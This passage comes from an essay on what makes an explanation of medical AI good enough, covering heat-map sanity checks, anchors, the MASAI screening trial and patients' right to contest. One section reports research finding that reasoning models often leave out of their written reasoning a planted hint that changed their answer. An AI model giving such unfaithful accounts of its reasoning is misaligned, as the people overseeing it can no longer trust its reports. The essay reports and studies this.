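2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and produce the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Maps from two common methods, gradients and Grad-CAM, changed as they should when the network's weights were randomised, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. A radiologist might well find a highlighted outline of a lung sensible, although it would have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing.

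Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, a map made with another method, Integrated Gradients, still showed the shape of a bird, but the areas it marked as evidence for and against the answer bore no relation to those in the original map.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heat map is the same whether a network was trained on the random diagnoses or the real ones, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

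Failing a sanity check may be weaker evidence against a saliency method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. When an image contains a single object, a faithful map may look much like an outline of that object.

Researchers also sometimes conclude too much from a pass, which shows that a map depends on the model's weights but can't confirm that it correctly shows what the model used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own maps, found that they changed a lot, and concluded that the highlighted regions seemed to be what the model really used. That doesn't follow, because a program that used the weights to colour pixels at random would also produce a different picture whenever the weights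 changed.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, it may seem more natural to ask whether the heat map points to the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, treating the outlines as correct. Other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured how much each map or benchmark outline overlapped with the correct outline, and how often its most important point fell inside the correct outline.

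Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heat-map methods, but in the preprint its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did especially badly on small or irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2% worse. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is part of the problem. Grad-CAM produces a 14-by-14 grid, which the software stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each square covers roughly 143 pixels in each direction.

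The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most puzzling. The model detected them very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but the map's most important point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Perhaps the map misreported a model that had looked at the device, or perhaps the map was accurate and the model had relied on something else in the image. The comparison can't tell us which, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge:

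| | The map reports the model correctly | The map misreports the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the diseased area** | The map matches the radiologists. | The map looks wrong, and the hospital may reject a good model. |
| **The model used something else** | The map looks wrong because it has exposed a fault. | The map usually looks wrong, but it could match by luck and hide the fault. |

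If a model relied on the word "portable" printed on an X-ray, a heat map that met this standard would highlight that word. It would then get the worst possible score for overlap with the radiologists' outline of the pneumonia, even though it correctly showed what the model used. Overlap measures either localisation, which is whether the map finds the disease, or plausibility, which is whether it highlights what a radiologist would have looked at. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) classes comparison with human annotations as a test of persuasiveness.

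Developers still offer this kind of evidence. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' markings. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest X-rays, clinicians rated 100 heat maps 4.39 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the score does not show how plausible its maps look when it is wrong. They might still look plausible, since participants in *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. The most useful finding in the PulmoX-Net review may be that clinicians saw signs in 9% of the maps that the model had responded to an artefact in the image.

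### A threshold for sufficiency

Ribeiro and colleagues offer something rare in this debate, a definition of a sufficient explanation with a number in it. Their explanations are rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions, A, that the patient meets and that nearly guarantees the model's output:

P(the output stays the same, given that A holds and everything else varies) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and τ (tau) is the threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. In one of their examples, a model classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", because the model almost always gives the same answer when those two words stay and the others change. Software builds the rule one condition at a time and estimates its precision by running the model on many varied examples. It also searches for rules with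 high coverage, which is the share of the varied examples that the rule applies to.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the same probability as one measure of faithfulness. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) applied anchors to health records and found a single-condition rule for predicting that a patient would die. The rule's precision was 0.96 and its coverage was 0.22, so it passed the threshold but applied to only about a fifth of the cases.

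For the man with pneumonia, suppose the software proposes this anchor: "If systolic pressure is below 90 after two litres of fluid and lactate is above 2, the system recommends a vasopressor." Suppose also that the faulty system always recommends a vasopressor for such patients when the X-ray came from a portable machine. When it came from another machine, the system recommends one 60% of the time, depending on many small factors. To vary "everything else", the software substitutes values from other patients, and whether the rule passes depends on which patients it uses.

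| Source of the other values | Patients with a portable X-ray | Precision of the rule | Sufficient at τ = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 95% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98 | Yes |
| All emergency admissions | 30% | 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.72 | No |

The patient, the model and the rule are the same in both rows. With intensive care records, the software would show the doctor a rule about blood pressure and lactate that met the threshold but omitted the fault. If the developer raised τ to 0.99, the rule would fall short of the threshold in intensive care too, and the software would have to add a condition. Adding "and the X-ray came from a portable machine" would bring the precision to 1 and show the doctor the fault. The definition does not specify whether τ should be 0.95 or 0.99, or which group of patients to use.

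The variations can also be unrealistic. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the parts named in the rule and laid a different picture over the rest, which produced dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies, results they called bizarre. *GANchors* (2019) objects that such pictures do not represent the images the model was trained to handle, and uses a generative model to make more realistic ones.

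Precision is also an average over everyone who fits the rule. The system might always recommend a vasopressor at a pressure of 60 but recommend it much less reliably at 89, and the rule could still pass. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes a stricter kind of rule, in which the output must be stable at every value the conditions allow. A doctor whose patient barely fits the rule would have good reason to prefer the stricter kind.

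τ measures only how constant the model's output is, whatever value the developer chooses. A system that recommended norepinephrine to every patient would have a precision of 1 for any rule.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, and *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) notes that researchers often interpret such explanations as persuasive in Herman's sense. Reasons that a model writes after giving its answer cannot have helped to produce that answer. "Reasoning models" write out steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer, but other things may influence it too.

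To test whether an explanation matches what the model did, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint and found that R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%.

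The two results for R1 differ by 20 points, so the rate evidently depends on the hints and the scoring as well as on the model. Newer models may do better or worse. But on either figure, a reader who relied on R1's reasoning to learn what had changed its answer would often have missed the cause. Researchers can also easily look for a hint they planted, whereas nobody in a hospital would know in advance to look for the effect of the X-ray machine.

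An explanation's plausibility may still be some evidence that it is faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that explanations rated more plausible also tended to score higher for faithfulness. The sample was small and a language model gave the plausibility scores, so the result is only weak evidence that plausible explanations are more faithful.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that phrases in written reasoning such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation and so make the system seem able to exercise judgement. This resemblance, they argue, makes deference possible but does not cause it on its own. People then defer if they also believe that the system knows more than they do. Many users see only a summary from a smaller model or a label such as "analysing", so the summary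 could omit an influence on the decision even if the full reasoning mentioned it.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment, and they acknowledge that written reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. The advice seems premature as a general rule. The evidence better supports a narrower rule, that doctors should treat written reasons as suggestions to check against the patient, not as a record of how the system reached its recommendation.

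### Faithful explanations can disagree

Different explanation methods often give different accounts of the same output. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which describes a system for detecting signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, two heat-map methods generally highlighted similar regions but occasionally differed over how far the abnormality extended and how severe it was. It is tempting to assume that at least one of the methods must be wrong when this happens, but a very simple model shows otherwise. Suppose that

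risk score = 0.02 × heart rate + 0.5 × lactate

and that a patient has a heart rate of 120 and a lactate of 4, while the average patient has 80 and 1. There are at least three ways to say which input mattered more.

| Question | Heart rate | Lactate | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would the score change if this value rose by one unit? | 0.02 | 0.5 | Lactate |
| How much of the score comes from this value? | 2.4 | 2.0 | Heart rate |
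| How much does this value add compared with the average patient's? | 0.8 | 1.5 | Lactate |

The gradient method answers the question in the top row. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which Adebayo and colleagues also tested, answers the question in the middle row. For a model this simple, SHAP, the method behind the ImmunoScore's charts, would answer the question in the bottom row. All three methods describe the model correctly, but a screen that showed only the "main factor" would show heart rate with one method and lactate with the other two.

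This is a serious problem for the standard, because "what the model did" does not identify a single explanation until someone chooses a question. The problem also affects interpretable models, though less severely, since a doctor who can see the whole formula can work out all three answers. The choice of question must also depend on what the reader needs to know, which was not supposed to matter under the standard.

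### Faithful explanations can be unreadable, or true of a bad model

How long an explanation can be also depends on the reader's needs. Herman describes a decision tree 40 levels deep, which developers might cut to ten levels so that people can follow it. A full tree of 40 levels would have about a trillion endpoints, while one of ten levels has 1,024. The cut makes the explanation usable but less faithful. Herman suggests building the most faithful version first and then simplifying it, so that engineers can measure how much faithfulness each cut loses. That seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much loss is acceptable, and a cut that makes no difference for most patients could still hide the model's reliance on the X-ray machine.

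An explanation can also be faithful, short and clear without helping a doctor recognize bad advice. Suppose the engineers find the fault and retrain the system without any information about the machine. It now relies on blood pressure, breathing rate and lactate, and the screen lists all three. The doctor sees the same explanation as before, but now it is true. She may find it just as convincing, and norepinephrine may still be the wrong choice, because the list does not show whether the model learned the right relationship between those measurements and what helps patients.

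Lack and colleagues make the same point about written reasoning. Even if it became perfectly faithful, it could accurately explain how the model reached a wrong answer, and readers might still accept that answer. They cite a study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

A faithful explanation can show that a model relied on something it should have ignored, provided the reader recognises the problem. If the model relied on the right measurements but weighed them badly, a doctor would learn more from knowing how often its recommendations had been right.

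## The view that proven accuracy is enough

On the third standard, a doctor who knows how often a system is right needs no explanation of any single recommendation. She can treat its output much as she treats a blood test, which she trusts because laboratories have checked it against known results, even if she doesn't remember the chemistry. People who hold this view usually accept that explanations have some value, but they think testing gives doctors better grounds for trust, and that a hospital that insists on explanations may end up with a less accurate system.

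### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London presented the best-known version of this view in a 2019 essay, which Blackman and Veerapen say made him a figurehead for one side of the debate. London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is "in its infancy", so doctors must often rely on treatments that work without knowing why. For example, psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Pierce and colleagues add that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew how it worked.

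Doctors have also relied on mistaken theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London concludes that the results of careful testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, the choice will lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests for some patients.

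Blackman and Veerapen support the last point with a short mathematical argument. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so

best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models.

This is true of the best models anyone could build, but a hospital has to choose among the systems developers have built from limited data, and a simple model is sometimes less likely to have learned the quirks of one data set. Requiring an explanation could also reduce accuracy by nothing, or by an amount close to the differences of 1% or less that Rudin reported.

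A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out a weakness in the comparison with lithium. A psychiatrist may not know what lithium does in the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She also knows when to hesitate, for instance because the trials included very few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. When an opaque system recommends norepinephrine for the man with pneumonia, his doctor may understand the drug as well as before but can't see which facts about him led to the recommendation.

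London could reply that software can have an indication, as a drug does. He wants regulators to restrict machine learning systems to the specific tasks they have been tested on, and Pierce and colleagues endorse this recommendation. The doctor would then know why she consulted the system about this patient, even if she did not know why it gave its answer. That reply seems fair, although a lot depends on how narrowly the regulator defines the indication.

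### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) bases the view on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing it is her, though he probably couldn't explain how he recognises faces.

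Durán and Jongsma apply this to an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their account, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because it comes from an algorithm that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
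- They have checked that its results reflect real features of the problem and are not artefacts of the model.
- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in the field have assessed the system.

Nobody has to follow the calculation to check any of these.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a post-hoc explanation cannot replace such checks. If a second program displays the features of a mole that led the first program to diagnose melanoma, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. But if testing can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic program, it can also justify trust in an opaque program that explains the diagnosis. Erasure is one way to test the explaining program. Durán and Jongsma partly allow for this, since they suggest adding transparency to the signs of reliability. At one point they call transparency necessary, which seems inconsistent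 with their claim that their theory does not require it.

A more serious difficulty is an old one for reliabilism. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that the process behind any belief can be described in many ways, and that its reliability can differ from one description to another. The recommendation for the man with pneumonia came from the hospital's software, but it also came from that software as used on men over 65, and as used on patients too ill to leave their beds for an X-ray. The software might be right 90% of the time under the first description and 60% under the last. A doctor advised to trust a reliable process would still not know which figure to use.

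### Why an explanation may not vouch for one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations don't solve this problem, even though an explanation concerns the patient in front of the doctor and not an average. Ghassemi and colleagues think that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to win the trust of staff, show how a system reached its decision or reduce bias, as people hope they will. They recommend rigorous validation instead.

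The weaknesses of heat maps described earlier support this view, but it does not depend on them. Even if a much better method gave faithful explanations 95% of the time, Rudin's objection would still apply, because the doctor would not know whether this patient's explanation was one of the faithful ones. The explanation was supposed to make up for the same weakness in the accuracy figure, which does not show whether the system is right about this patient. Another author, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, observes that an explanation also gives the system a second way to be wrong.

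Still, an imperfect second check can be useful if it tends to fail in different cases from the first. Explanations can also be more informative in bulk. An engineer who looked at thousands of them might notice that the X-ray machine kept appearing in them, even if many were inaccurate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations this way, to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

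Pierce and colleagues also see a use for explanation in medical research. They accept accuracy as an "epistemic warrant", a good enough reason to believe the advice, in most daily practice, but they think improving care for future patients requires more. Their example is kidney injury in sepsis, which is associated with a higher risk of death. A system could predict kidney injury very accurately without showing whether preventing it would save lives, because sepsis can also kill in other ways. To find better treatments, researchers would need to know how many of the deaths are due to the kidney injury. That requires an explanation of the disease, which a list of the factors behind one prediction would not provide.

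### What has to be proven instead

A system can be accurate at one task and dangerous when used for another that looks very similar. Blackman and Veerapen discuss a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the records because hospitals treated asthmatic patients so intensively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

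Critics of opaque models often cite this case, but London thinks the model was right about who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed that care. He is right that a claim of accuracy has to specify the decision the model will be used for. However, more testing on records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the prediction, and a trial that sent home patients it rated low-risk might have exposed the mistake by harming people with asthma. Inspecting the model before a trial is much cheaper and safer, so this example supports doing that even if nobody explains the model's outputs afterwards.

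Once the developer has specified the decision, the hospital needs external validation at sites that had no part in building the system, because a model may have learned patterns specific to one hospital's practices. It also needs results for subgroups, such as older patients or those with other serious illnesses, with enough patients in each for a reliable estimate. If a system is correct for 45 of 50 patients in a subgroup, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%.

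Tests on old records also can't show what clinicians will do with the output. One of the critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that people respond differently to an algorithm than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. An accurate program may therefore not help patients. A prospective trial, which follows patients treated with and without the system from the start, tests the software and the people using it together.

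After the trial, the hospital has to keep checking whether the outputs are right. In sepsis treatment, nobody can establish whether an output was right for a single patient, so the hospital could only compare outcomes across groups of patients, preferably with random assignment.

### A trial with 105,934 women

Breast screening in Sweden has produced unusually good evidence of this kind. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, a commercial system gave each woman in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images. The radiologists therefore knew where to look,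 but the software gave no reasons for its scores or marks.

In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported the main results, which covered interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

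| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the data are compatible with a fall of about a third or a modest rise. The trial established that screening with AI missed about as many cancers or fewer, with less reading for the radiologists.

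The evidence of higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from finding additional cancers, some of which might never have harmed the women who had them. The gain was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring. The trial measured the accuracy of screening, so its results can't show whether fewer women will die.

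For a woman with a score of 4, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. The justification was that sorting mammograms this way had worked about as well as double reading across a very large group. For those who think proven accuracy is enough, the example is persuasive because an explanation of her score would have added little to that evidence.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial and could look at the areas the software marked, so the trial tested the software and the radiologists together. Both groups worked without explanations, so the trial can't show whether explanations would have helped. Some radiologists may still want them. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, cites researchers who attribute radiologists' distrust of AI partly to its unexplained recommendations about individual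 women.

### Exceptions hidden in an average

Pierce and colleagues concede that accuracy justifies using a system for a group of patients but cannot show where the system goes wrong for one of them. As an invented example, suppose that a hospital tests a system for diagnosing sepsis on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom take drugs that suppress the immune system and can prevent a fever.

| Patients | System right | Doctors right |
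|---|---|---|
| 950 not taking the drugs | 874 (92%) | 798 (84%) |
| 50 taking the drugs | 26 (52%) | 42 (84%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 840 (84%) |

The hospital should prefer the system based on the overall figures, but for the 50 patients on the drugs, the system does little better than chance. If doctors relied on their own judgment for those 50 and on the system for everyone else, they would be right about 916 patients, more than if they relied on either one for all patients.

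Blackman and Veerapen have a good reply to this kind of case, which is that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the test data, as she would with a drug trial. To do that, she needs to know how developers built and tested the system, but she does not need an explanation of its output. Publishing the table above would be enough to warn her. They add that an explanation would not guarantee that a model works on new kinds of patients, since a wrong answer can come with sensible reasons.

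The reply works only for exceptions that somebody has counted. If the hospital had never separated out the patients on these drugs, the doctor would see only the 90%. A faithful explanation might then help by showing that a normal temperature had lowered the patient's score, which would give a doctor who knew about his medication a reason to discount the result. She might have suspected the problem from a general list of the system's inputs, but the list would not show how much temperature had mattered in his case. This seems to be the best argument for explaining individual outputs even when a system has been well tested, though it depends on the doctor noticing the problem.

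### Different hospitals and changing software

Accuracy can also fall when a system is used in a new place. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who argues that doctors can often expect a drug to work much as it did in its trial, but that a model may perform worse at another hospital in the same city. The author cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment system, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

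Sometimes the software works as before but its output means something different. In the Sepsis ImmunoScore's external test, where 22% of patients had sepsis, a "very high" result meant a chance of roughly 70%. In a department where only 5% of patients have sepsis, the same result, with its likelihood ratio of 8.3, would mean a chance of about 30%:

odds before the result = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds after the result = 0.053 × 8.3 = 0.44

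probability = 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.30

An explanation of one output would not have fixed the lighting in Thailand or told a doctor how common sepsis was in her department. Both problems call for testing the system where clinicians will use it. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it hinders two practical aims: making models that work in new settings and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. On that approach, an explanation is justified only if it serves one of these aims, and local testing may often be a better way to make models work in new settings.

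The comparison with drugs has two further weaknesses. In a passage that Pierce and colleagues quote, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. Developers who could have built a more intelligible system may therefore owe doctors a reason for not doing so.

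Developers can deal with part of the first difference by freezing a version of the software, testing it, and then testing each update as if it were a new product. This can take years. The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and reported its main result in January 2026. A vendor that had updated its software in the meantime would be selling a version the trial did not test. Repeating a trial of that size for every update is hardly realistic, so hospitals will have to rely on smaller tests and monitoring, and regulators will have to rely on rules about which changes need more evidence. Even a frozen version can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or change how they treat patients.

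### Accurate predictions and value judgements

Durán and Jongsma themselves argue that accuracy can justify a doctor in believing a result but is not enough to justify treatment, because deciding what to do takes a further judgement. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

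A standard formula from decision analysis makes the disagreement precise. Let p be the probability of infection, B the benefit of treating a baby who will develop it, and H the harm of treating one who won't. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or

p > H / (H + B).

Suppose the algorithm correctly estimates the risk at 20%. A doctor who thinks the benefit of antibiotics is nine times the harm should treat at any risk above 10%, so she prescribes them. A doctor who thinks the benefit is three times the harm should treat only above 25%, so he waits. A more accurate algorithm would not resolve their disagreement.

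Recommending a treatment, unlike reporting a risk, requires a judgment about which outcomes matter most. The AI Clinician, for instance, is designed to reduce deaths, but a patient who cared more about avoiding suffering might choose a different treatment. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should rank several suitable treatments, and that the doctor or the system should add the risks and side effects of each. They attribute the problem to the lack of choice rather than the opacity of the algorithm. Their argument is mostly convincing. A doctor needs to know what a system is designed to achieve, but its makers can state this once on the label without explaining each output. Whether the patient is owed reasons is a separate question.

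### The comparison with clinical guidelines

Doctors already follow a lot of advice whose basis they have never examined. Durán and Jongsma compare medical AI with MRI scanners, which most doctors use without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They instead compare AI with clinical practice guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh each recommendation along with everything else they know about the patient, without reconstructing the reasoning behind it. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat an opaque system's output in the same way.

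This is a realistic description of how careful doctors could use AI, and it addresses the worry that they must either understand a system completely or follow it blindly. But a guideline is easier to evaluate than an AI recommendation without an explanation. A guideline usually states which patients it applies to, so a doctor can see when her patient is different, and other experts can read it and object. A system that recommends norepinephrine for a single patient at a particular time gives her much less to compare with what she knows.

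The comparison with guidelines is also an odd defence of proven accuracy. If half of guideline recommendations rest only on opinion, doctors are following unproven advice, and their acceptance of it doesn't show that they should. An AI system that has proved accurate in a good trial could be better supported than many guidelines, but a system without such a trial lacks both the evidence needed to meet this standard and the stated reasons that allow people to criticise a guideline.

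*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making (2024)* proposes that hospitals use systems that have passed external and prospective validation, and also give doctors and patients practical, incomplete explanations to discuss. The article also warns that eagerness to deploy AI conflicts with the time such validation takes. A hospital in a hurry could easily end up with only the explanations, since software can produce them in seconds.

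## The view that clinicians must be able to justify the decision and patients to contest it

Suppose the hospital's sepsis system had passed a large trial, and the man with pneumonia survived but lost two toes. Norepinephrine can cause this because it narrows blood vessels, which can cut off blood to the fingers and toes. His daughter asks why the doctor chose it over more fluid. If the doctor answered that the system is right nine times out of ten, she would describe the system's accuracy without explaining why she chose the drug for this man. If she answered that she found the information on the screen convincing, the daughter would reasonably want to know what it was.

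Under the fourth standard, an explanation is good enough when the doctor can use it to defend her decision to a colleague, a patient or a court, and the patient can use it to contest that decision.

A system's accuracy is not enough to defend a decision made with it, because a defence concerns that one decision. A doctor who follows an accurate system without noticing that she has opened another patient's record can't defend what she did, even if the drug happens to be right. Her confidence isn't a defence either, because other people can't examine it. A colleague or a judge can check whether the man's blood pressure stayed low after two litres of fluid, and they can argue about whether that was a good enough reason.

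A doctor may be able to justify a decision that the patient has no means of contesting. She could write a note that satisfied every colleague while the family never learned that software had recommended the drug. The family, for their part, might know something that she doesn't. Suppose the system has the man's weight as 58 kg when he really weighs 85 kg. Doctors commonly aim to give a patient in septic shock about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram early on:

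target at 58 kg = 58 × 30 ml = 1.74 litres

target at 85 kg = 85 × 30 ml = 2.55 litres

After two litres, the system would count his first dose as complete, when he was still half a litre short. His daughter knows roughly what he weighs, so she could challenge the recommendation if she knew what weight the system had used. She wouldn't need to understand anything else about the model.

### Minimal criteria for the doctor's defence

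A doctor needs some information about the software to defend a decision it influenced. In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) propose that this information cover at least the origin of the data, how the system uses data, the risk of bias, and the system's performance and uncertainty. They leave out the algorithm's inner workings, which they consider neither completely necessary nor sufficient for understanding what an output means in practice.

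Their examples show how a doctor might use such facts. A program that assesses ovarian cysts from images alone doesn't use the patient's age, menopausal status or family history, so a doctor who knows this can take them into account herself. Wrist monitors measure heart rate less accurately on dark skin, so their readings may falsely reassure staff about Black patients. One program distinguished moles from melanoma very well, but only in good photographs. A doctor who knew that could justify ignoring its result for a blurred picture, and knowing the mathematics behind the result would not have changed her decision.

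The doctor treating the man with pneumonia might learn that the developers trained the system on records from two large city hospitals, and that it uses his weight and X-ray but nothing from her bedside examination. She might also learn how patients fared in its trial, that it had done slightly worse for patients over 65, and that it rated norepinephrine only just above more fluid for him. Knowing that the two options were nearly tied would probably help her most, because she could more easily defend either treatment and would find it hard to justify treating the output as decisive.

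The near-tie is also the only one of these facts specific to this patient. The hospital could print the rest on a label like Duke's "Model Facts" sheet. The minimum is therefore close to what supporters of proven accuracy already want doctors to have, but its purpose here is to give a colleague or patient something definite to object to.

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues think a partly explained treatment recommendation is more likely to be acceptable if it agrees with clinical guidelines. This seems right, because the guidelines can supply the missing reasons. But a doctor most needs reasons when the system departs from the guidelines, and a label will rarely include those reasons.

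They also point out that most patients can't understand accuracy figures and confidence intervals or judge how these should affect a decision. Patients therefore depend on a doctor who understands the system well enough to explain the figures to them.

### What a patient needs in order to object

In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm set out what information a patient needs in order to contest an AI diagnosis. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues summarise this as information about the use of the patient's personal data, the risk of bias, the system's performance and how far the AI was involved in the decision. An explanation of how the system had used the man's data could have revealed the wrong weight. The AI's involvement is not among the minimal criteria, but the family can't question the software's part in the decision unless somebody tells them it had one.

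Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current methods do not adequately answer many of the questions a patient could reasonably ask. They start from the philosopher John Passmore's idea that people ask for an explanation because of a particular gap in their knowledge. An adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from "All men are mortal". Similarly, a patient who asks why staff used a contrast agent in her ultrasound scan may hear how the agent reflects sound waves, when she wanted to know whether they suspected a particular disease.

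A patient may question a diagnosis out of uncertainty, surprise or suspicion. An uncertain patient wants to know how strong the evidence is. A surprised patient expected a different diagnosis and wants to know what ruled it out. A suspicious patient thinks something may be wrong with the process, perhaps because a company stands to profit. Ploug and Holm list questions that such patients might ask, and the man's daughter could ask the doctor several of them with small changes.

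| The daughter's question | What the list of main factors offers | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this drug and not more fluid? | Signs that he was very ill, which fit either treatment | A comparison of the two treatments for him |
| What information does the system have about him? | Three measurements | Every input, including the weight of 58 kg |
| How good is it? | Nothing | Trial results, preferably for men of his age |
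| Why did you follow its advice? | Nothing | The doctor's own account |
| Who made it, and do they have a conflict of interest? | Nothing | Disclosure by the hospital |

Part of the argument is technical. Ploug and Holm say that most explanations describe which inputs matter to a system in general, not why it reached its conclusion about one patient. This overstates the problem, because LIME, which they call probably the most used method, explains a single output by making small changes to the input, and the Sepsis ImmunoScore's SHAP chart also concerns one patient.

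They are more convincing when they say that these methods often fail to explain why a system rejected the alternatives. A doctor diagnosing a patient looks for the disease that best accounts for the symptoms, so she has compared several and can say what counted against the others. A counterfactual explanation partly does this, though it would not show the daughter that fluid would have been worse for her father.

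Better methods might overcome these difficulties, but they would not help answer questions about the doctor's judgement or the company's interests, because the model does not contain those answers. This point seems to be the most durable part of the argument.

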